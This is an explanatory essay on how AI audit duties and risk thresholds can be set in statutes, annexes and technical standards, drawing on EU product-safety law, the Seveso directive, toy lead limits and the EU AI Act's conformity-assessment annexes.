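# Writing AI Audits and Risk Thresholds into Law: What Statutes, Technical Annexes and Standards Can Settle

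## What an AI audit law has to specify, and where each rule can be written

An AI audit law obliges a company that builds or uses an AI system to let an independent outsider examine it against stated requirements and report the result. New York City adopted one in 2021 for software that employers use in hiring and promotion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of the largest online platforms, and Illinois now requires them for developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Other laws rely more on numerical thresholds than on auditors. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP), and it puts extra duties on the model's provider.

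Whoever drafts an AI audit law has to decide what to specify and which document to specify it in. A number can go into the statute, an annex, a regulator's rules, a technical standard or a company's own policy, and the choice determines who can change the number later.

### Audit, evaluation, certification, conformity assessment

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, found that people use "auditing", "impact assessment", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. The group's later overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), still describes third-party assessment as a family of closely related practices. Loose usage matters more in a statute than at a conference, because it can decide whether a company must hire an outsider or may check its own work.

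The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this definition in its glossary entry *Audit*. ISO defines "audit evidence" and "audit criteria" separately, in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). The definition of audit is broad enough to include a company examining itself. In AI audit laws, the term generally has a narrower meaning, an examination against stated criteria by a party independent of the developer, ending in a reported conclusion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Lange and colleagues, 2024) classes internal audits as self-assessment because conflicts of interest undermine the assurance they could give to outsiders.

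An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by asking it virology questions or having it try to break into a simulated computer network. An auditor may use the results as evidence, but can't draw a conclusion from a score until somebody has specified what score is good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the study of companies as well as models. In the paper's sense, an audit involves both evaluation and "verification", which means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's report of how much compute it used.

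Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, person or organisation meets a given standard. Buyers can rely on the certificate without reading the underlying audit or test. In EU product law, a conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the law before it goes on sale. Lam and colleagues cite an argument that the conformity assessments in the EU AI Act amount to audits, though the Act does not call them that. The argument is persuasive when an outside body does the assessment, but calling it an audit gives it too much credit where the law lets makers assess their own products.

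### The parts of an audit

Any audit, whether of a bank's accounts or a language model, has a subject, criteria, evidence, a level of assurance, a conclusion and a report. If a law requires an audit but doesn't specify one of these, the auditor or the company paying the auditor decides it. Lam and colleagues found that most proposed AI laws gave little guidance on how to perform an audit, on auditors' qualifications or on quality control. The guidance legislators did write was mostly about independence.

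The subject of an audit could be a single model, the product around it (with its filters, tools and user accounts) or the whole company. Brundage and colleagues argue for the company, because harm can come from a model that a developer uses only internally or from theft of the model's weights, and no test of the public product would reveal either risk. They call it an abstraction error to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole. However, a company's safety practices are much harder to reduce to a checklist than a model's test scores.

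Audit criteria are the requirements against which an auditor judges what they find. Lam and colleagues set a demanding condition: each criterion must be verifiable or observable, and must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is obtainable in practice. "The system is fair" fails that condition, while "The company has calculated selection rates by sex, using the past year's data" meets it but claims far less. Much of the difficulty in writing AI audit law lies in getting from broad aims like fairness to criteria that an auditor can check.

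An auditor can test the system itself (direct assessment) or check the truth and quality of records the company submits from its own testing (indirect verification). Lam and colleagues think direct assessment guards better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification is more efficient at large companies that already have internal audit teams. If a law doesn't specify which method to use, audits will probably use the cheaper one.

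The level of assurance is how much confidence the audit's conclusion is meant to give. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives the auditor more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no auditor would be able to meet a legal requirement to rule out such deception.

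The conclusion is the auditor's judgment on whether the subject meets the criteria. It distinguishes an audit from an impact assessment, which typically ends in an open list of risks. Bogen recommends that evaluators define, before they run a test, what range of results is acceptable or what level would cause concern. A company that has already built and announced a model has a strong incentive to find its score acceptable.

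Other people use the audit report to learn what the auditor concluded and how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with a full version for the board (and in some cases the regulator) and a redacted one for the public. They also want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid, so that a conclusion lapses when its assumptions stop holding. A developer can change a model within days of an audit, so an annual certificate is a poor fit.

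### Three kinds of number

AI laws and company policies are full of thresholds, and readers routinely mistake one type for another.

A coverage trigger decides whether a duty applies at all. The EU sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set one at 10^26. A developer that crosses such a threshold must test, report or submit to audit, but crossing it breaks no rule and does not show that the model is dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk that is useful as an initial filter because companies can measure it easily and forecast it early. Early forecasting matters because a developer needs to know whether a pre-training duty will apply before training starts, when nobody can yet observe the model's abilities.

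A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, such as the ability to guide a person without scientific training through making a biological weapon. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this is the most common type of threshold in the frontier AI frameworks that developers publish to set out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Capability is a closer proxy for risk than compute is, but the danger also depends on who can access the model, what they want and how well prepared everyone else is.

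A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of stated severity. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that such a limit might forbid a system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points, though X and Y are hard to set. They consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three kinds of threshold but the least usable today, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

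The labels in company documents are not a reliable guide to what is a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out that the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's 2023 framework were in fact levels of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's definition of severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The developer's framework attaches no probability to those figures, so they only define how bad an outcome has to be before the policy covers it. The framework does not state how likely the company is willing to let that outcome become.

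### Where a rule can be written

The table runs from the instruments that are usually hardest to change to the easiest.

| Instrument | Who writes it | How far it binds | What a change takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The legislature | Fully | A new act |
| Annex to a statute | The legislature | As fully as the articles | A new act, or a delegated act where the statute allows one |
| Delegated act (EU) or agency regulation | The European Commission, or an agency | Fully, within the powers the statute grants | The Commission's or agency's own procedure |
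| Technical standard | A standards body, through committees of experts | Voluntary, unless a law gives it legal effect | Agreement in the committee |
| Code of practice | Usually regulators, companies and outside experts together | Mainly those who sign | A new round of drafting |
| Guidance | The regulator | Not binding on courts, though companies tend to follow it | A decision by the regulator |
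| Company framework | The developer | Not at all in law, unless a statute obliges the developer to keep to it | A decision by the company |

An annex comes after a law's articles and contains lists, procedures, forms or numbers. It is as binding as the articles, and the practical difference is who may revise it. In the EU, the legislature can empower the Commission to amend an annex by delegated act, but only for "non-essential" parts of the law, so legislators have to decide in advance which of their choices are non-essential.

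This ordering is rough, because updating a voluntary standard can also be slow when many parties must reach consensus, and the speed of agency rule-making varies by jurisdiction (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *From Principles to Rules*). Voluntary standards can also have legal effect. In the EU, a product that meets certain officially recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law, which gives companies a strong reason to follow those standards even though no parliament voted on them.

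Schuett and colleagues would decide who should write a given requirement by looking at which body has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating, whose incentives match the public's, and whether the body above can supervise the one below. These considerations often conflict. Developers know most about testing their own models and can rewrite a framework quickly, but the law is meant to restrain them. A standards committee dominated by industry has a milder conflict of interest. One remedy Schuett and colleagues mention is for the regulator to keep the power to decide whether complying with a standard counts as complying with the law.

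### Precise rules and open standards

A technical standard is a detailed specification, but lawyers also use "standard" to mean almost the opposite, an open test of conduct such as "drive at a reasonable speed". They contrast this with a rule, such as "do not exceed 70 miles per hour".

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic economic treatment, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when a court or regulator judges what they did. Rules therefore tend to cost more to write, since somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for whoever judges the act. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be very simple and applying a standard can mean weighing a dozen circumstances.

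If writing a rule costs W more than writing a standard, and the rule saves s each time somebody applies it, the rule breaks even after roughly W/s uses. A speed limit applies to millions of drivers, so it breaks even quickly. Frontier AI has few developers (16 companies signed the safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024), so the savings accumulate slowly, and the facts may change before they cover the extra cost. But Kaplow argues that when people can easily work out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is settled later. This matters where the harm could be a mass-casualty event, because learning afterwards what "reasonable" meant would be too late to prevent it.

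Take one duty written both ways. The open version reads: "Before release, the developer shall test the model adequately for the ability to assist in making biological weapons." The precise version reads: "The developer shall not release a model that scores 40% or more on test Y." (The test and the figure are invented.)

Under the precise version, the auditor runs the test, gets 37%, and the model passes. This takes little work, and two auditors should agree on the result. But the score depends on how the test is run. Schuett and colleagues stress the importance of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's latent abilities through prompting, software tools and further training, which can raise the score significantly. A developer that wants a low score can put less effort into elicitation. To prevent this, the drafter has to specify the tools, the prompts and the number of attempts, and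 each added detail can go out of date. The rule can also be over-inclusive, if a harmless model scores above 40% because the questions mostly tested textbook recall, or under-inclusive, if a dangerous model scores below 40% because the test left out the laboratory steps that matter.

The open version survives all of that because "adequately" covers better methods without an amendment. But it fails the condition that Lam and colleagues set for audit criteria, since an auditor cannot reach an unambiguous opinion on adequacy alone. Somebody further down the table has to define adequate testing, and if no regulator or standards body does, the developer will.

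Schuett and colleagues sketch an intermediate version that names model evaluations and red-teaming (adversarial testing), lists the types of capability to cover, and requires that independent third parties take part and that the results inform the decision to deploy. An auditor can check most of these requirements, and none of them specifies a score. A legislature can also specify the procedure exactly but leave the outcome open, by requiring the developer to state its own threshold before testing and then publish how the result compares.

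For frontier AI, the same paper recommended starting mainly with principles, under close oversight, and moving towards rules as governments build up expertise. One exception was duties to report information to government, which could be quite specific from the start because the categories are fairly clear and companies have reasons to withhold information. The paper's stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It accepts that anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules. The case for caution still holds for testing, at least. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote in September 2026 that it remains notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

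Regulation sometimes moves from rules to principles, rather than the other way round. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Schuett and colleagues add that the comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear technology came out of the US military, so its first regulators knew more about it than the industry did.

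## How product-safety law divides the work between statute, annex and standard

European product law made a similar move from detailed rules to principles in 1985. Until then the European Community, the EU's predecessor, had tried to put technical detail into its directives. Every member state had to agree to each one, so a directive could take many years and be out of date by the time it passed. Meanwhile each country kept its own product rules, so a machine that was legal in France might be illegal in Germany. The Council of the EU's *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985) called for urgent action on these technical barriers to trade.

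The resolution's method, known as the New Approach, divides the work between legislators and standards bodies. Its first principle is that legislation should cover only essential requirements for safety or some other general interest, according to *The 'New Approach'*, an explanation by CEN, one of the three European standards bodies. An essential requirement is a result the product must achieve, such as not catching fire in normal use. Standards bodies then write the technical specifications for achieving it. These specifications are voluntary, so a company can use its own design if it shows by other means that the product meets the essential requirements.

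The Low Voltage Directive of 1973 had already worked roughly this way. It applied to electrical equipment rated between 50 and 1,000 volts for alternating current, required the equipment to be safe, and left the technical details to standards. Its one prominent number, the voltage range, determined which equipment it covered.

In 2008 the EU turned the method into a template, the New Legislative Framework. As Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act*, a European Parliament briefing, the framework supplies reference provisions that legislators apply in each sector's law, so that the rules for lifts, toys and radios resemble one another. The main text is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). According to its preamble, the decision can't bind later legislators, and the template is instead a "clear political commitment".

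Under the Decision, legislators should avoid technical detail in essential requirements wherever possible, but word them precisely enough to create binding obligations. An assessor must also be able to judge a product against them even where no standard exists. These demands are hard to satisfy together, as they are in a duty to test an AI model "adequately", and in practice the system depends on standards being available. As an exception, the Decision allows the law itself to contain detailed specifications where health, safety or clarity requires them. Most of the numbers in EU product annexes rely on this exception.

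### Getting a toy to market

Suppose a company wants to sell a painted wooden train in the EU. The 2009 toy-safety directive requires that toys not endanger users' safety or health when children play with them in a foreseeable way. That requirement is too general to tell the company which paint to use or how large to make the wheels, so the company turns to EN 71, a series of European standards for toys.

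EN 71 is a harmonised standard, which a European standards body wrote at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft such standards. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A toy that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to a Commission proposal published by the Europaudvalget (2025), the Danish parliament's European affairs committee, more than 3,600 harmonised standards support EU law.

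The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on flammability proves nothing about chemicals. An authority that finds a compliant toy dangerous can still order it off the market. Member states and the Commission can also object to a standard that falls short of the law, and the Commission can decline to publish it. The presumption changes who has to prove what. If a company shows that it followed the standard, the authority has to explain why that wasn't enough. Otherwise, the company has to persuade an assessor that its product meets the essential requirements.

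Next the company must carry out a conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council set out a range of procedures, called modules, from the least to the most stringent, and legislators choose among them for each sector according to the risk. *Differences between conformity assessment modules* (2008), an official European Commission note, explains that the number of modules was kept as small as possible while still suiting the widest range of products. In most modules, the outside assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has judged competent and notified to the Commission.

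| Module | What it covers | What the outside body does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Design and production | Nothing in the basic form; variants A1 and A2 add supervised product tests |
| B | Design only | Examines the design, usually with a specimen, and certifies the type |
| C | Production, after B | Nothing in the basic form; the maker declares that its output matches the certified type |
| D | Production, after B | Approves and monitors the maker's quality system for production |
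| E | Production, after B | Approves and monitors the quality system for final inspection and testing |
| F | Production, after B | Tests every item or a statistical sample |
| G | A single item, design and production | Examines and tests that item |
| H | Design and production | Approves and monitors the full quality system; variant H1 adds an examination of the design |

Module A involves no audit, and module H is the closest to the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want for frontier AI, since the notified body examines how the firm designs, builds and tests its products. The legislature sets the level of assurance by choosing a module, without defining "assurance" or giving it a number. This is perhaps the most useful drafting in the framework. The legislature specifies the procedure tightly in an annex and can reuse it for products nobody had thought of in 2008.

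If harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements for the train and the company has followed them, it may use module A and sign off its own product. If the standards leave a gap or the company has departed from them, it must pay a notified body for module B and then follow module C. So although EN 71 is voluntary, few toy makers have a reason to ignore it, because doing so takes more time and money.

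Finally, the company writes a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the train. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product meets all the applicable rules, though shoppers may take it for an official seal of approval. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that the manufacturer knows the design and production process best and should stay responsible for the whole assessment. A notified body's certificate doesn't shift that responsibility. In the preamble to the Decision, the Parliament and Council also concede that earlier criteria had not produced a uniformly high standard of work among notified bodies. Those bodies' failures are a reason for AI legislators to be careful about copying the model.

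### An annex that counts tonnes

Most of these laws put their essential requirements in an annex, so an annex can be as vague as any article. But some annexes contain numbers that have lasted for decades.

The Seveso III directive of 2012 covers industrial sites that hold dangerous chemicals. Its Annex I lists hazard categories and named substances, with two quantities in tonnes for each. A site that reaches the smaller quantity belongs to the lower tier and must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. A site that reaches the larger quantity belongs to the upper tier and must also produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan. The quantities are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, and 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia.

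A company could try to stay outside the law by holding a little less than the limit of several substances. The annex closes that gap with a summation rule. For each substance, divide the quantity on site (q) by the qualifying quantity in the annex (Q), then add the results:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + ... ≥ 1

If the sum reaches 1, the site is covered even though no single substance reaches its own limit.

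A site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia. Against the lower-tier quantities, the sum is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1, so the directive applies. Against the upper-tier quantities, it is 6/25 + 25/200 = 0.365, so the site needs no full safety report. The operator does the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and the site is covered if any sum reaches 1. Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic to inhale, so they count together under health. A tank of hydrogen, which is flammable but not toxic, would count only under physical hazards.

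The rule works because tonnes are easy to verify. An inspector can read delivery records and tank gauges, and the operator can work out its own status before building anything. The annex defines the relevant quantity as the maximum present or likely to be present at any one time, so an operator can't avoid the rule by running down its stock before an inspection. Seveso's drafters didn't have to define "toxic" themselves, because the hazard categories come from the EU's general rules for classifying chemicals, which specify the criteria and refer to laboratory methods.

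The annex's quantities must partly reflect judgement or bargaining. One tonne of chlorine counts as much as five tonnes of ammonia at the lower tier and eight at the upper tier, and those ratios can't both come from one scale of toxicity. Adding the fractions assumes that the hazards accumulate, which is doubtful if the two tanks stand at opposite ends of a large site. Nobody seems to mind this imprecision much, because the quantities only determine which sites have to do the safety work. A site wrongly included bears some extra cost, and one wrongly left out still has to obey workplace-safety law.

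The Seveso directive requires upper-tier safety reports to describe possible major accidents and their probability, or the conditions under which they might occur, but it sets no maximum probability. Instead, the operator must demonstrate that the plant is safe enough, and the national authority judges the demonstration. Seveso therefore defines precisely which plants it covers but sets no risk threshold, so people are wrong to cite it as a model for putting AI risk limits into law.

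Accidents also led to revisions. The EU tightened the entries for ammonium nitrate after the chemical exploded at a fertiliser plant in Toulouse in 2001. The legislature kept control of the quantities in Annex I but let the Commission update the directive's other annexes by delegated act.

### An annex that limits lead

Some numbers in the toy directive make a toy illegal if it exceeds them, rather than only triggering a duty. Annex II limits how much of 19 elements, most of them metals, can migrate out of a toy and into a child's body. The limits differ by material, because children swallow more of some materials than others. For lead, they are 2.0 milligrams per kilogram in dry, brittle or powdery material such as chalk, 0.5 in liquid or sticky material such as finger paint, and 23 in material that a child has to scrape off, such as the coating on the wooden train.

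The EU calculated these limits from a 2010 estimate by the European Food Safety Authority that a daily intake of about 0.5 micrograms of lead per kilogram of body weight could lower a child's IQ by about one point. The authority found no evidence of a level below which lead is harmless. For a child of 7.5 kilograms, that intake is 3.75 micrograms a day. Children also take in lead from food, water and dust, so the EU allotted toys only 5% of the total, or 0.1875 micrograms. It assumed that a child might swallow 100 milligrams of brittle material, 400 of liquid and 8 of scrapings in a day. Dividing the allowance by those amounts gives about 1.9, 0.47 and 23.4 milligrams of lead per kilogram of material, roughly the figures in the annex.

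The previous limit for brittle material, 13.5, comes from the same formula, using an older tolerable intake of 3.6 micrograms. When toxicologists lowered their estimate, the EU could recalculate the limit without reopening the debate over how to regulate toys. AI has no comparable formula yet that converts an accepted amount of harm into, for example, a score on a virology test.

Two of the inputs are judgments rather than toxicology: that a risk of this size is tolerable, and that toys should account for 5% of it. Germany believed that its own national limits for several metals protected children better and went to court to keep them, but the Court of Justice dismissed its appeal in 2015. A number in an annex settles which limit manufacturers must meet, even if disagreement about acceptable risk continues.

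The standard EN 71-3 sets out the test. A laboratory keeps a sample of the toy in dilute hydrochloric acid at body temperature for two hours, imitating a child's stomach, and measures how much of each element dissolves. The legislature sets the limit, and a laboratory anywhere in the world can use the test to apply it. A new toy-safety regulation, adopted in November 2025, will replace the directive in August 2030 and keeps migration limits of this kind.

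### When a number holds up

Both annexes rely on a quantity that an inspector can measure, a test or counting method that the parties accept, and evidence that connects the quantity to harm. Seveso needs less of that evidence because its numbers only trigger duties. The lead limits need it in full because a company can be barred from selling a product that exceeds them by a fraction of a milligram.

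Cigarettes show what happens when the test method is weak. EU law limits tar to 10 milligrams per cigarette and nicotine to 1, as measured by a smoking machine under ISO standards. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that draw in air and dilute the smoke in the machine, but a smoker's fingers and lips partly cover the holes. When a Dutch public health institute had cigarettes tested with the holes taped over and the machine puffing harder, nearly every brand exceeded the limits. The quantity was measurable and the harm was beyond dispute, but the agreed method did not measure what smokers inhale. This is close to the elicitation problem in AI testing.

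Annex I of the EU's 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, by contrast, contains 23 sections of "general safety and performance requirements". Devices must perform as their manufacturer intends and be safe and effective, and any remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Software must follow the state of the art in development, risk management and security. These requirements are deliberately general enough for makers of both heart pumps and diagnostic software to follow, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

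ISO 14971, the standard device makers use for risk management, doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk either. It requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria, which the notified body then reviews. I can't fault the drafters much, since a level of risk that is tolerable for a heart pump would be absurd for a thermometer. But technical annexes and standards have often left these levels unspecified, which is a reason not to count on either to supply a missing threshold.

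The same annex does contain one prominent number. Parts of a device that enter the body may contain more than 0.1% by weight of certain carcinogens or hormone-disrupting substances only if the manufacturer can justify it. The drafters wrote a figure here because laboratories can measure concentration and toxicologists had already classified the substances. They wrote goals elsewhere because those conditions were missing.

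Judged by the same conditions, training compute can trigger duties, as tonnes of dangerous substances do under the Seveso Directive, but its link to harm is too weak to justify banning a model. The weak point of capability scores is the test method.

### Whether a standard is law

Standards carry so much of the detail that it matters whether they count as law. The EU's Court of Justice took up the question in 2016 in *James Elliott Construction*. An Irish builder had used crushed rock from a supplier, Irish Asphalt, under a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

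The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law. The Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and publishes the reference. The standard then has legal effects through the presumption of conformity. The Court did not make standards compulsory, and it held that the standard in this case didn't bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract.

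Standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and sell them to fund their work. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, three of them about toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards are part of EU law and people must be able to find out what they require. The Court did not decide whether copyright can exist in such standards.

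The reasoning is hard to fault, but it has created problems for the standards system. According to Ashton, the rulings that raised the status of harmonised standards have further slowed their delivery, and the requirement of free access has complicated publication. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, reports that copyright restrictions have kept some standards based on international ones from reaching the Commission at all. Industry groups want compensation if standards become free. Private committees could write standards quickly when these were only recommendations, but once standards are law, the Commission has to check them as it would other law.

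### The American alternative

US agencies more often make a private standard compulsory. Under incorporation by reference, a regulation names a particular edition of a standard, which then binds companies as if the agency had printed it in full. Under Circular A-119, a White House Office of Management and Budget policy last revised in 2016, agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A 1995 statute contains the same preference.

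Incorporation, the American method, gives an inspector a definite text to enforce, while the European presumption lets a company meet the requirement another way. But if the standards body publishes an improved edition of an incorporated standard, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. That would be a serious drawback for AI testing, where a method can be obsolete within a year.

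Toy law again offers a way around this problem. In 2008 Congress made a private toy standard, ASTM F963, mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the revision becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects within the first 90 that it doesn't improve safety. The law therefore stays current with the standard, while a public agency holds a veto. But Congress wrote the limit for lead in children's products into the statute itself, and that limit is now 100 parts per million of total content. Total content is simpler to test than migration but a rougher guide to how much lead a child absorbs.

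Access to standards has also been disputed in the US. Federal law requires incorporated material to be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, but this has not always meant free of charge. Public.Resource.Org posted incorporated standards online, ASTM and other standards bodies sued, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held that the non-commercial posting was fair use.

### Repairs to the European system

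The EU is revising the framework, mainly because standards take too long. When no adequate harmonised standard exists, the Commission can adopt its own technical text, called a common specification. *Omnibus IV* (Council of the EU, 2026) confirms that compliance with a common specification stays voluntary and earns the same presumption of conformity as compliance with a harmonised standard. On 9 June 2026, Council and Parliament negotiators agreed to extend the power to adopt common specifications to a range of existing product laws. The Commission must normally ask the standards bodies first. It may skip that step only as a last resort, where a lack of cooperation from international standards organisations blocks a European standard. Ashton reports that this special power is limited to 48 months.

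Industry objected to the plan, saying that it preferred to keep setting standards itself and that the process for writing common specifications was unclear. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to go much further and replace the present system with a permanent, independent body of legal and technical experts inside the Commission. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants an early check on draft laws that would, among other things, stop legislators handing political questions to standards committees. BusinessEurope is surely right on that last point, and legislators are most tempted to hand over such questions when they regulate AI.

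In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation would set clearer deadlines, let interim documents support conformity before a full standard is ready, and create repositories where anyone can read the standards for free. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. That would be an improvement for lifts and batteries, but four years is still longer than several generations of AI models. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technology, particularly software, among the problems that prompted the revision. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation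 Regulation* (2026), small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of smaller firms.

The Commission has also planned to revise the 2008 framework. Its evaluation found that the framework concentrates on the moment a product first goes on sale, although a repaired or recycled product may need to be assessed again. The drafters were thinking more of physical products such as washing machines than of language models, but the problem is worse for software that changes every few weeks. The standards meant to support the EU AI Act are already late, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies are writing them.

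## What the EU AI Act's annexes fix, and what they leave to standards

The EU AI Act applies the product-safety template to software and likewise relies on harmonised standards for the technical detail. A company that sells software for sorting job applications can learn from the annexes whether the high-risk rules cover it, what it has to document and who has to check the result. Neither the articles nor the annexes limit how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject.

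### A hiring tool's route to market

Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk, under eight headings that include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The employment heading covers software intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

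This coverage trigger depends on the system's "intended purpose" rather than a numerical threshold. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, defines this as the use the provider intends, including any use specified in its instructions and sales materials. A vendor therefore can't advertise a product as ranking candidates and then describe it to regulators as a filing system. If a recruiter adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants, the recruiter, rather than the chatbot's developer, may take on the provider's duties.

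A provider can also argue that its listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the regulation's official text on EUR-Lex, a provider relying on this exemption must still document its reasoning before sale and register the system, though registration is now simpler. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so a CV ranker remains high-risk.

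Next the provider compiles its technical documentation under Annex IV, which has nine points and resembles an auditor's request for evidence. The file must describe the system's design choices, the origin and labelling of its training data, the measures for human oversight, and the tests and metrics the provider used, with dated and signed test reports. It must give the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom it is meant to be used, and explain why the chosen metrics suit the system. It must also list the harmonised standards the provider applied or, if the provider applied none, describe how it met the requirements.

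All this helps a regulator investigate a complaint, and much of it would not exist if the law didn't require it. But Annex IV specifies only which figures go in the file, not what values they must reach. A tool that recognises 60% of qualified women could have documentation just as complete as one that recognises 95%. Smaller companies face lighter paperwork, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists simpler documentation for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms among the amendments.

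The provider then checks its own work under Annex VI, the "internal control" procedure, which takes up less than a page. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file for ten years in case the authorities ask for it.

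This procedure is module A of the product-safety template with a quality-management duty added. It isn't an audit, because no outsider has to examine the hiring tool before employers start using it, even though the technical documentation Annex IV requires would give an auditor plenty to examine.

### Which systems meet an outside assessor

Article 43 decides which procedure applies.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor before sale |
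| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | Annex VI | None |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Biometric systems, where standards are missing or the provider has applied them only in part | Annex VII | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum services |
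| AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law | Where that law and the maker's choice of procedure call for one |

Among the stand-alone uses in Annex III, then, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus confirms this in explaining a new list of codes for the kinds of AI system that each notified body is competent to assess. The codes cover AI in regulated products, biometric AI and the underlying technologies, and there is no code for hiring tools because no notified body has to assess them.

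Even for AI in the last row of the table, third-party assessment is not guaranteed. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if the product requires such an assessment, but some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards use a procedure without a notified body, as the toy maker did with EN 71. According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer keeps that choice when the product contains high-risk AI.

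Annex VII shows what the legislature could have required for hiring tools. A notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system and then examines the AI system's technical documentation. It can have full access to the training, validation and testing data where relevant and necessary. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can ask for access to the model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. After certification, it makes periodic visits, which the annex calls audits. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years.

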